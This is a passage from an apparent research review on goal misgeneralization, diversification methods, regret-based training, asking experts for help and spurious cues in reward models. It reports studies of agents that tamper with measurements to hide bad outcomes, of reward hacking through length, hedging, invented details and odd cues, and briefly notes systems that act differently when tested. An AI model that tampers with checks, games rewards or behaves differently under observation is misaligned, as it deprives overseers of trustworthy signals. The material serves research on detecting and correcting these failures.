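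ACE still needs new levels, although it doesn't need rewards in them. Armstrong and colleagues moved the coin because Langosco and colleagues had already shown that its position was the problem.

### How often the unlabelled data must disagree

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines why such methods succeed. OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data. The paper compares DivDis with D-BAT, a method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that trains one model normally, then a second that fits the same labels but gives a different answer on every unlabelled example.

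The results depend on the *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled examples on which the spurious cue and the intended feature point to different labels. At a mix rate of 100 percent, every unlabelled waterbird is on land and every landbird is on water. D-BAT's second model can then disagree with the first on every example by using the bird. DivDis's objective, however, penalises this solution, because a head that uses the bird is the exact reverse of one that uses the background. At 50 percent, bird and background are independent, which suits DivDis. But half of the pictures still pair bird and background as the training data does, and D-BAT penalises a model that uses the bird for agreeing with the first model on those pictures, even though its answers are correct.

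Benoit and colleagues proved this for a simple two-dimensional task and confirmed it on images that pair a digit with a vehicle, where accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the mix rate moved away from each method's best value. Adjusting the weight of the disagreement term did not make up for the loss. The effect was much smaller on CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the cue. When the mix rate went from 100 to 50 percent, average accuracy fell from 84.6 to 82.8 percent for D-BAT and rose from 84.8 to 86.1 percent for a version of DivDis.

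DivDis's Waterbirds result comes from its ideal case, because bird and background disagree in half of the pictures in the unlabelled set it uses. Someone who doesn't know what the spurious cue is cannot check whether their own data are equally suitable.

### Disagreeing only where it is likely

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, offer what amounts to a reply to this half of the criticism. They publish a version of ACE for classifiers that needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. With two heads and two classes, 0 and 1, there are two ways to disagree. For each way, the method finds the k unlabelled examples in a batch on which the heads are already closest to disagreeing like that, and trains them to do so more confidently. It ignores the rest of the batch. The loss on the unlabelled data is

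(1/k) Σ_A [−log P₁(0) − log P₂(1)] + (1/k) Σ_B [−log P₁(1) − log P₂(0)],

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two heads assign, A holds the k examples on which head 1 is most likely to answer 0 while head 2 answers 1, and B holds the k examples for the reverse. With a lower bound of 10 percent and a batch of 64 pictures, k is 3.

If one head classifies perfectly by the bird and the other by the background, the pair has the lowest possible loss as long as the bound for each kind of disagreement does not exceed its true rate. The pair minimizes the DivDis loss only when the two features are independent, and the D-BAT loss only when they always disagree. Even when the pair minimizes the loss, training may not find it, because other pairs can have the same loss.

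In tests on six data sets with complete correlation, ACE's performance still depended on the bound. With a bound of 10 percent, ACE beat the other methods at a mix rate of 10 percent but got worse as the rate rose. With a bound of 50 percent, it beat them at mix rates of 50 percent and above but did poorly below that. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying many bounds and keeping the highest one that does not noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. This gave a very strong signal on synthetic images and a moderate one on real photographs, but they chose the cut-off knowing the true mix rates and test results.

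Daniels and colleagues also address how to choose other settings without group labels. Lee and colleagues had found on ordinary Waterbirds that accuracy on held-out labelled data predicted worst-group accuracy well. But when background and label are completely correlated, a model that uses only the background scores perfectly on such data. Daniels and colleagues found that in this case DivDis's loss on the held-out labelled data was unrelated to its test error, while ACE's combined loss on labelled and unlabelled data tracked test accuracy almost perfectly.

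One application of ACE is closer to supervising AI agents. A model must judge whether an agent's work had a good outcome, using examples where automatic measurements report success or failure. In the trusted examples the measurements are always right, so good outcomes and reports of good outcomes always occur together. In the untrusted examples the agent sometimes tampers with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. ACE came within one point of the best existing detector on one benchmark. On the other, it clearly beat two simple baselines but not the best detector, which learns from cases where the measurements contradict each other. ACE does not use such cases, so it might still help against an agent that leaves no traces of failed tampering.

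Choosing a head in this application required no labeled examples. The agent tampers only to make bad outcomes look good, so where the heads disagree, the intended head is the one that predicts a bad outcome.

### Different is not the same as right

Benoit and colleagues also argue that disagreement alone does little to determine what the second model will learn. Suppose the correct labels of four unlabelled pictures are 1111. Any two of the seven candidate labellings 0000, 1010, 0101, 1100, 0011, 1001 and 0110 agree on at most half of the pictures, so they are diverse enough for either method. Yet none gets more than two of the four right. Benoit and colleagues prove that n unlabelled examples can have 2n − 1 such candidates, none better than guessing. A flexible enough network could fit the training labels and any one of these patterns.

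In practice, networks learn some patterns more readily than others, and the outcome depends on whether this bias favours the intended feature. Benoit and colleagues tested this on the fully correlated version of Waterbirds by varying the network and its ImageNet pretraining. The table gives some of the worst-group accuracies, in percent, with the better of DivDis's two heads chosen using the true labels.

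| Network and pretraining | Standard training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-layer ResNet, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| 50-layer ResNet, without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
| 50-layer ResNet, with labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| Vision transformer, with labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |

Switching from the best choice to the second best lowers DivDis's result by 21 points and D-BAT's by about 10. The best choice also varies by task. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday object pictures, the vision transformer in the last row was the best of the ten options for both methods. ImageNet's labels include many kinds of bird, so pretraining on them probably explains much of the preference for birds over backgrounds. Pretraining may not create a similar preference for an unknown goal.

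Which unlabelled data works best also depends on the network. Benoit and colleagues built two unlabelled sets for the same training data. With one set, D-BAT scored 89.2 percent using a simple fully connected network and 56.7 percent using an 18-layer ResNet. With the other set, the scores were 55.4 and 77.0 percent. The two networks learn different cues first, and each unlabelled set consistently contradicted only one of those cues. Good unlabelled data for one model can therefore be nearly useless for another. Benoit and colleagues designed these sets to produce the effect, so the results do not show how common it is.

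Daniels and colleagues only partly answer this point. They argue that confident disagreement pushes the boundary between classes into regions with few examples, and that the boundaries of human concepts lie there too. The second claim is itself an assumption about inductive bias, and they did not compare different image networks. They also acknowledge that heads may learn to disagree about unrelated features.

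### More cues than candidates

Training more heads to make sure that the intended feature is among the candidates did not improve the best results in Benoit and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds. When they increased the number of heads from two to five for each method's second-best network, D-BAT's best result stayed at 57.1 percent. DivDis's stayed between 48 and 52 percent, and got worse with 64 heads.

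Extra heads help somewhat when the data contain more cues. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on collages of four small images (a digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph), all completely correlated with the label. With four heads, the best accuracy for each feature, in that order, was 99.4, 75.1, 66.1 and 53.4 percent. Two heads did worse on all four features, but even with four, the best result on the photograph was barely above guessing, when 68.7 percent was possible. If the photograph had been the intended feature, choosing among the heads would not have recovered it. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) report in *Predicting is not Understanding* that real image data seem to contain many more than two predictive features.

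A person can choose the coin over the right-hand wall because the coin is one of the options. If ACE had instead produced "go right" and "reach the wall", the person would have had to choose a wrong goal, unless they could reject both.

### Situations nobody has collected

Unlabelled data are useful only if they include situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. Before the pandemic, the developer of a scheduling assistant like the one Shah and colleagues describe could have collected millions of unlabelled requests without finding one that the pandemic affected.

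*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes making models disagree on hard training examples instead of on a separate unlabelled set. This cannot separate the two features when they are completely correlated, because both predict the same label on every training example, including the hard ones.

Rare situations are a problem even if the unlabelled data include them. The version of ACE described above selects no examples when the lower bound is under about 3 percent, at the batch size of 64 that Daniels and colleagues used for photographs. A second version, which they used for unbalanced data, always selects at least one example per batch, which is 1.6 percent of a batch of 64. If two goals call for different behaviour in only one situation in 10,000, that version would train the heads to disagree almost entirely on situations where they should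 agree. Larger batches would help, but someone would still have to collect enough data to include the rare cases and set a bound low enough for a difference that nobody has yet seen.

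## How does the problem change when the learner acts in the world?

Unlike a bird classifier, an agent influences which situations it meets next, so its own actions can take it outside its training conditions. Shah and colleagues give an example from a grid world where an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. The agent can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one attacking monster. They trained it on short episodes, when monsters were usually present and shields were useful. In longer episodes, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters after about 25 steps, but it kept collecting shields it no longer needed.

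Agents also learn from weaker evidence than image classifiers do. A classifier is given the correct label for each training picture whatever it answers, but an agent's reward depends on what it does. If it runs past a coin, it gets no reward and no indication that the coin was worth 10 points. A level that could correct a wrong goal therefore helps only if the agent at some point does the right thing in it, perhaps by accident.

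After training, even clear feedback may not change an agent's behavior. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that kept following the wrong bot even though its input included its past rewards. They point out that it could in principle have noticed from those rewards that it was visiting the wrong places.

It can also be hard to say which action is the mistake. In one task used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse collects single-use keys to open chests, and only opening chests is rewarded. A short detour to pick up several keys can be the fastest way to open several chests, so collecting a key is not wrong in itself. A mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake makes too many of these detours, but the excess is visible only over a whole sequence of actions.

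An agent may also have more than one wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that their choice between them was often inexplicable. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. If so, an agent could pass many tests and still switch to another goal when some unnoticed detail changes.

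The maze agents of Brown and Young were more consistent. A ranking fitted to three quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7 percent of the rest. Some of the preferences came from earlier training. When an agent learned to seek one object and then another, it still valued features of the first, even if the second did not share them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent learned to value the second object's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Someone who searches only the latest stage of training for exceptions could therefore miss the source of a wrong goal. These results come from one type of network in small mazes, with one training run for each sequence of goals.

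Finally, a system that behaves differently when it believes it is in a test gives its testers no informative errors.

### Searching for regret

Developers of agents do have one advantage, which is that they can often generate new situations in a simulator. The difficulty is knowing which ones to generate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to choose them by *regret*, the shortfall between the reward an agent gets and the best reward possible. For a policy π in a level θ,

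G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected total reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. Training becomes a game against an adversary, a program that chooses the levels. The adversary looks for the mix of levels Λ with the highest average regret, and the agent learns to make that regret as low as possible:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ).

This objective is called minimax expected regret.

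Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, and it picks up the proxy goal of going to that corner. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse gets a reward of 0 when it could have got 1, so its regret is 1. The adversary will therefore choose such mazes. This works even if nobody suspects the corner, because regret depends only on the mouse's reward and the best possible reward.

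Regret is used here like a reference model's errors in Just Train Twice (JTT), to find the rare cases in which the learner does badly and give them more weight. But JTT works best with a fixed list of errors, whereas the adversary changes its choice of mazes as the agent learns. Once the mouse can fetch cheese from the middle of a maze, regret on such mazes falls and the adversary chooses others.

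Low reward is a poor substitute for regret. In some mazes, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so every policy gets 0. These mazes teach the mouse nothing, much as a mislabelled picture on JTT's list teaches a classifier nothing useful. Their regret is also 0, because no policy could do better, so an adversary that maximises regret does not choose them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimised reward, and in most of their training set-ups about 80 percent of the mazes it collected were unsolvable. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

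### Rare mazes and the training tolerance

Two theorems compare this objective with the usual one of maximising average reward over a fixed mix of levels. They separate non-distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy perfectly is also best for the intended goal, from distinguishing levels, where it may not be.

Theorem 1 is the result described earlier for the usual objective. If the share α of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the tolerance ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment. Suppose also that distinguishing levels make up a larger share β of deployment, and that in each of them some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible reward. Then, by the same theorem, training may stop at a policy that falls more than βC short of the best average reward in deployment.

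By Theorem 2, if minimax expected regret training brings the worst-case regret to within ε of the lowest achievable value, the agent's average reward in deployment is within ε of the best possible. This holds for any proxy goal, however rare the levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are in the original training mix.

Suppose the cheese is worth 1, the tolerance ε is 0.01, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 in 1,000 training mazes and 9 in 10 deployment mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner, and never passes the cheese on the way, has the following regret:

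| Who or what picks the mazes | Share with cheese away from the corner | Average regret | Within the tolerance of 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 0.1% | 0.001 | Yes |
| Deployment | 90% | 0.9 | No |
| Adversary | 100% | 1 | No |

Standard training can stop with this mouse, because its average reward of 0.999 is well within the tolerance. Regret-based training must continue, because its tolerance in effect applies to each maze rather than to the average. It would reject even a mouse that fetched the cheese in every maze but one, since the adversary could choose that maze every time.

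Theorem 2 holds because the deployment mix is one of the mixes the adversary could have chosen, so regret in deployment cannot exceed the worst-case regret. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because an agent that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in each one. Training has brought the worst-case regret within ε of zero.

The guarantee requires the deployment levels to be among those the adversary can choose. The adversary must also find the worst mix, at least approximately. If its choice always comes within η of the highest regret, the loss in deployment is at most ε + η.

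The requirement that the agent sees the whole level is harder to meet outside a grid world. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the mouse has time to open only one. Whatever the mouse does, its regret is at least 0.5 for one of the two positions. The adversary can keep choosing between these two levels, and training then doesn't correct a mouse that loses 0.4 by going to the corner in some other maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such cases, which permits more loss when the unavoidable regret is higher. They mention a refinement of the objective that could address the problem.

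### Mice, cheese and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds of 13 by 13 squares.

| Task | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Reach the cheese | Reach a dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Open chests with keys | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

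The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. The baseline method, domain randomization, draws new levels from the fixed mix throughout training. The two regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on those. PLR (prioritized level replay) fills the store only with levels drawn from the same mix. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the results if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes could move walls or the mouse but could not move the cheese out of its usual place, so ACCEL could make variants of a distinguishing level but could not turn other levels into distinguishing ones.

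Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of the levels in the corner and key tasks, and about 1 percent in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods were already reliable at 1 percent, and some at lower shares. These methods did better because, in nearly every set-up, their stored levels included far more distinguishing levels than the original mix.

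In the dish task with 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, domain randomization gradually stopped failing as training continued past 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should lower ε. But when distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

These thresholds also depend on inductive bias. To make the dish easier to learn, the researchers included its position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position only once. When they included the dish's position only once, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. The regret-based methods did about equally well either way, which is encouraging for cases where nobody knows which goal is easier for the network to learn.

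### When the regret estimate is wrong

Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible reward, which a program can work out in these mazes from the shortest paths. With exact regret, ACCEL avoided the wrong goal in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 1 level in 100,000. In most realistic tasks nobody can compute the best reward, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes, so researchers have to estimate it.

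Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried estimating regret as the highest reward the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average reward there. If the mouse has always gone to the corner, it has never found the cheese, so both rewards are 0 and the estimated regret is 0, even though the true regret is 1. The estimate is the same as for an unsolvable maze until the mouse finds the cheese by accident.

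Such accidents are fairly likely when there is only one piece of cheese to find. They are less likely in the key task, where a distinguishing level has only three chests and a high reward requires opening them quickly. In that task, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. Its estimates led it away from the distinguishing levels, and multiplying stored levels seems to have made the error worse. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a related problem, in which the adversary favours levels where the agent does badly only by chance. Work on better estimates continues, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

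Every regret-based method except ACCEL with exact regret failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also placed the cheese at 122 positions in a single maze and found that some otherwise successful agents missed it at isolated positions. The theorem rules out such failures only when the adversary finds the worst levels.

### Levels that can be built, and rewards that can be trusted

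Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include distinguishing levels once the adversary has identified them, but not that anyone knows the proxy goal. In another experiment, none of the original levels were distinguishing, but ACCEL's random changes could move the cheese anywhere, and ACCEL avoided the wrong goal. The designers needed to know only that the cheese could be in different places, which is much less than knowing that the mouse would learn to go to the corner.

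Even this knowledge may be missing, as with the scheduling assistant and the pandemic. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that learned world models will widen the range of training situations, and that more capable AI systems will make better adversaries. A better adversary would search the available levels more thoroughly, but the theorem would still not cover a deployment level that the simulator cannot produce.

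Their other assumption is that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. This is riskier here than in ordinary training, because an adversary that maximises regret will favour levels with some kinds of reward error. Suppose a bug in 1 maze in 10,000 lets the mouse score 5 by running into a wall. A mouse that fetches the cheese as intended scores 1 there, so its regret is 4, which is higher than for any failure in a maze without the bug. An adversary that could calculate regret exactly would choose this maze over all others and train the mouse to exploit the bug. Under domain randomization, such mazes would make up 0.01 percent of the training levels. All the experiments used a correct reward, so they do not show how serious this problem would be in practice.

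### Asking an expert

If no distinguishing level is available before deployment, the agent might still recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent on the usual levels, with the coin at the end, and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played the random levels. Whenever a measure of its uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert chose the first agent's next action.

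They first measured uncertainty by how evenly the agent spread its probability over the possible actions, along with four similar measures. With each measure, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked at the wall on the far right, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came to a coin in the middle of a level. One would expect this of a capable agent with a wrong goal, because running right has always worked and so it has no doubt about what to do next when it reaches the coin.

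Trinh and colleagues then tried to detect unusual observations directly, using a detector called Deep SVDD. It learns to enclose the training observations in the smallest possible sphere and flags anything far from its centre. The detector did barely better than the action-based measures when applied to the game's images, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when applied to the agent's internal representation of those images, but even then its requests for help had no visible connection with the coin.

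Asking for help at random moments worked about as well as using the detector and clearly better than using the measures based on actions. Trinh and colleagues suspect that this is because random requests are spread over the whole level, so the expert can step in before the agent has passed the coin. Asking for help reduced the harm from the wrong goal, but this benefit did not depend on recognising that anything was wrong.

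They trained two policies for requesting help on the random levels to see how much better an agent could do, though such training would not be possible for an unforeseen situation. Both policies did far better than the other methods, and better than the expert playing alone. The policy that saw the game's images asked for help in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was not. The policy that saw only the agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin in view (6.1 percent) than without it (13.4 percent). It mostly asked near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

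Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably does not include the coin. During training the coin was always at the end, so the agent could do well without representing it. The evidence is indirect, though, because the policy may rely on ledges and ignore a faint trace of the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent got the coin slightly more often than chance would explain, which suggests that such a trace can exist. If the representation does omit the coin, no measure of uncertainty based on that representation could prompt a request for help at the right moment.

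Results on other tasks are similar. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control to an expert, in 19 environments that included grid worlds, video games and a robot arm. No method was the best in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several. When the researchers trained the deciding policy with access to the expert and the test tasks, performance improved substantially in 10 of the 19. Their version of CoinRun made the levels harder but did not move the coin, so the results are more informative about agents that lack skill than about agents with a wrong goal.

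Danesh and colleagues' method for tuning how readily an agent asks for help might carry over. A developer has to make this choice before seeing the situations in which the agent will need help. The researchers simulate the problem by training a weakened copy of the agent on a few tasks and letting the original agent act as its expert. Methods tuned this way ranked first in 14 of the 19 environments. The developer still needs a rough idea of how badly the agent will do after deployment, and the simulation reproduces a lack of skill more naturally than a wrong goal. In both studies, the experts were programs that could answer at every step, whereas human experts would be slower and sometimes wrong.

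Asking for help is also useful when the reward is unreliable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent never observes a reward and learns only from what a mentor does when asked, so a faulty reward function cannot mislead it. Both this paper and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in any similar situation. The 2025 agent needs only the distance between its current situation and the nearest one it has already asked about, so that it can ask again when that distance is large.

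Much then depends on the measure of distance. Two frames of CoinRun, one with a coin in the middle of the level and one without, differ by only a few pixels. If the measure places them close together, the agent will not ask for advice, and it will apply advice about the frame without the coin to the one with it. A useful measure would have to place the two frames far apart, but the agent's training did little to teach it to distinguish them.

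## Can reward models be cleared of cues their makers did not think of?

A program can check whether a mouse has reached the cheese but not whether a chatbot's answer is helpful. Developers therefore train the chatbot to score highly on a reward model, which has learned from human comparisons of paired answers. If the reward model relies on a spurious cue, the chatbot learns to produce that cue.

### From comparisons to a score

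A reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual approach, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A difference of 2, for example, corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people mostly chose the longer answer, or the one that agreed with the user, the reward model can predict their choices by rewarding length or agreement. The exceptions are comparisons in which people chose the answer that was shorter or agreed less with the user. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats this as the same problem that image classifiers have with backgrounds.

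Chatbot training starts from an existing language model, π_ref, and looks for a model π with a high average score, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from π_ref. The best solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but one scores 0.2 higher because it is longer. If β is 0.1, the longer answer becomes about 7 times (e²) as likely as the other.

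Such biases persist in recent reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They padded correct answers to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477, then compared both versions with wrong answers. An older reward model did no better than chance with the unpadded answers but usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded. Padding made several newer models more likely to prefer the wrong answer. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. All five models also preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure".

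### When one repair strengthens another cue

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what happens to a chatbot when developers correct for length alone. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on the score

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100,

where a token is a word or part of a word. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran the training four times with each value.

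| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so the repair would have looked successful if only that and length had been checked. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both to decline.

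Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Hedges take up words, and reward models tend to score them badly, so dropping them now raises a chatbot's reward in two ways. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. A model trained to be brief may also leave out reasoning that would have helped it find the right answer.

### Why a benchmark can miss the problem

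Benchmarks for reward models use a fixed collection of answers, but a chatbot in training produces its own answers, in which length, quality and confidence may be related differently.

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of quality, length and confidence, and a repair removes the length term. The repair looks perfect on the benchmark because the score no longer depends on length and still depends on quality and confidence. Its effect on the chatbot depends on the answers π_ref gives. If the three features are normally distributed in those answers, each feature's average under π differs from its average under π_ref by the feature's covariance with the score, divided by β. With β = 1, removing the length term therefore changes average quality by minus the covariance of length and quality, and average confidence by minus the covariance of length and confidence.

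| Covariance of length and quality | Covariance of length and confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Better answers, but a stronger second bias |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Bias substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Lamparth and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that the same reward model, repair and benchmark data are compatible with all four outcomes. No score computed from the benchmark data can distinguish these outcomes, even if it uses the true quality of every answer.

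They also prove that a different test is sufficient. It compares the chatbots that result from the original and repaired reward models on the true quality of their answers and on every spurious feature except the one repaired. The test requires a list of those features, and passing it establishes only "no substitution within the measured panel".

Their re-test of a published length correction shows that a benchmark figure can mislead. Across all answers to a set of general instructions, the correction reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But chatbot training favours some answers to a prompt over others. Among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models tended to give shorter ones higher scores after the correction, and in three of them length mattered more than before. When the researchers used the corrected scores to pick the best of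 several answers to maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of the five models.

None of the 30 published repairs that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution, though many may still have worked. Twelve improved a chatbot's answers, but their developers did not track other biases.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues saw the same pattern in UrbanCars, where making a classifier rely less on the background made it rely more on the object. Anyone who repairs cues one at a time therefore needs to train a chatbot after each repair and measure all the known cues again, including those already repaired. Even then, a cue that nobody is measuring may grow stronger.

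### Searching the training data for unlisted cues

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, search for unlisted cues in text classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task does not logically require. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, for example a test for the word "never".
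2. A program runs the code on the training data and keeps the patterns that go along with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. GPT-4o edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern.
4. The patterns that pass define groups for retraining, so nobody has to label the groups by hand.

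On MultiNLI, the benchmark of sentence pairs, UNMASK selected ten patterns, including the familiar cues of word overlap and negation. BERT used nine, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pretraining, used six. The third step matters because a pattern can be common in the data without affecting the model. A contrast such as "always" in the first sentence and "never" in the second multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, but neither model relied on it. Retraining with the confirmed patterns raised BERT's accuracy on a test of misleading word overlap from 52.4 to 65.0 percent.

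On CivilComments, where the cue is the mention of a demographic group, UNMASK found six of the eight groups human annotators had labelled, missing "male" and "female". Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent, about the same as the 70.1 percent earlier researchers reached with hand-labelled groups.

UNMASK gets its task knowledge from the language models, which assess whether an edit has changed the correct label. A manual check found that 94 of 100 accepted edits had preserved the label. On film reviews, requiring edits to preserve the label worked as intended. Many words correlated with positive or negative labels, but removing them while preserving the sentiment did not change the classifier's predictions, so UNMASK reported no spurious cues.

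Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps on a benchmark of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. They found that preference was associated with length, formatting and apologetic refusals. They had no reward model to test, so they could show only that these associations exist in the data, not that a reward model relies on them. The refusals came from a set of safety-related prompts, where refusing may often be the right response. The method can't find cues that are hard to express as a line of code, and flattery is probably one of them.

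### Asking for reasons, then testing them

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes cues in ordinary language. GPT-4o first explains why a reward model preferred one answer to another, and a smaller model learns to give similar explanations. The smaller model then proposes several reasons for each new pair, such as "uses more formal language". Another language model adds the described feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A reason passes if adding the feature raises the first answer's score and removing it lowers the second's. Further training makes the smaller model favour reasons that pass.

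Even in its best result, only 48.4 percent of the trained explainer's reasons passed both tests, compared with 35.6 percent of GPT-4o's. Its reasons predicted which answer the reward model preferred with 91.6 percent accuracy, compared with 74.6 percent for GPT-4o's.

From 50 pairs of answers, He and colleagues identified six possible biases in one reward model:

- padding
- polished language
- repeating the user's own details
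- covering more than the user asked
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

GPT-5.5 helped decide which of the reward model's preferences had little to do with quality. To repair a reward model, the researchers took human comparisons, had GPT-4o add one of these biases to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. The table shows percentage accuracy on a benchmark of answers designed to fool reward models.

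| Reward model | Before | After training on extra ordinary comparisons | After training on targeted comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The ordinary comparisons alone account for more than half of each gain, and knowing the biases added between 0.4 and 3.1 points. The researchers also added the biases only to rejected answers, so a reward model could overcorrect and learn to penalise these behaviours when it should ignore them. Penalising statements of uncertainty would be harmful, because honest answers sometimes need them. The benchmarks He and colleagues used cannot rule out overcorrection, because they consist of fixed answers.

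### A bias for triple spaces

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for features that a reward model favors but a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges undesirable. A language model reads sample answers with their scores and suggests features that might explain the scores. Other models rewrite answers with and without each feature. The search keeps the features on which the reward model's and Claude's judgments differ most, generates variations on them, and repeats the process. The researchers check the final candidates themselves.

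When applied to a leading reward model, the search found 17 candidate cues in 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them held up on new data. One candidate came from an answer that happened to contain a typing error. Typing errors lowered the reward model's score, but a variation, extra spaces between words, raised it. The search ended with triple spaces, which few people would have put on a list of likely biases.

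Another candidate pointed to a more serious problem. When users asked about events that had never happened, the reward model favoured answers that quoted a named official. The researchers then tested invented details in general. These raised the score by 2.5 points on average, although Claude preferred the answers containing them in only 16 percent of comparisons.

### Weakening cues without a diagnosis

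Other methods try to make a reward model ignore certain features without first finding out whether it uses them. PRISM, the method of Ye and colleagues, changes the training objective for a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b to

−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b) − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ corr(r, Φⱼ)²,

where each Φⱼ measures one suspected cue. K is close to 1 when the two answers are alike in all the suspected cues and falls towards 0 as they differ. The first term therefore asks for a bigger difference in score when these cues cannot explain the choice. The second penalises any correlation between the score and a suspected cue.

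PRISM can handle several cues at once, but someone has to list them. Ye and colleagues used simple rules to measure length and vocabulary variety, and GPT-4o to rate sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Helpfulness is a strange choice, since it is close to what a reward model is supposed to reward.

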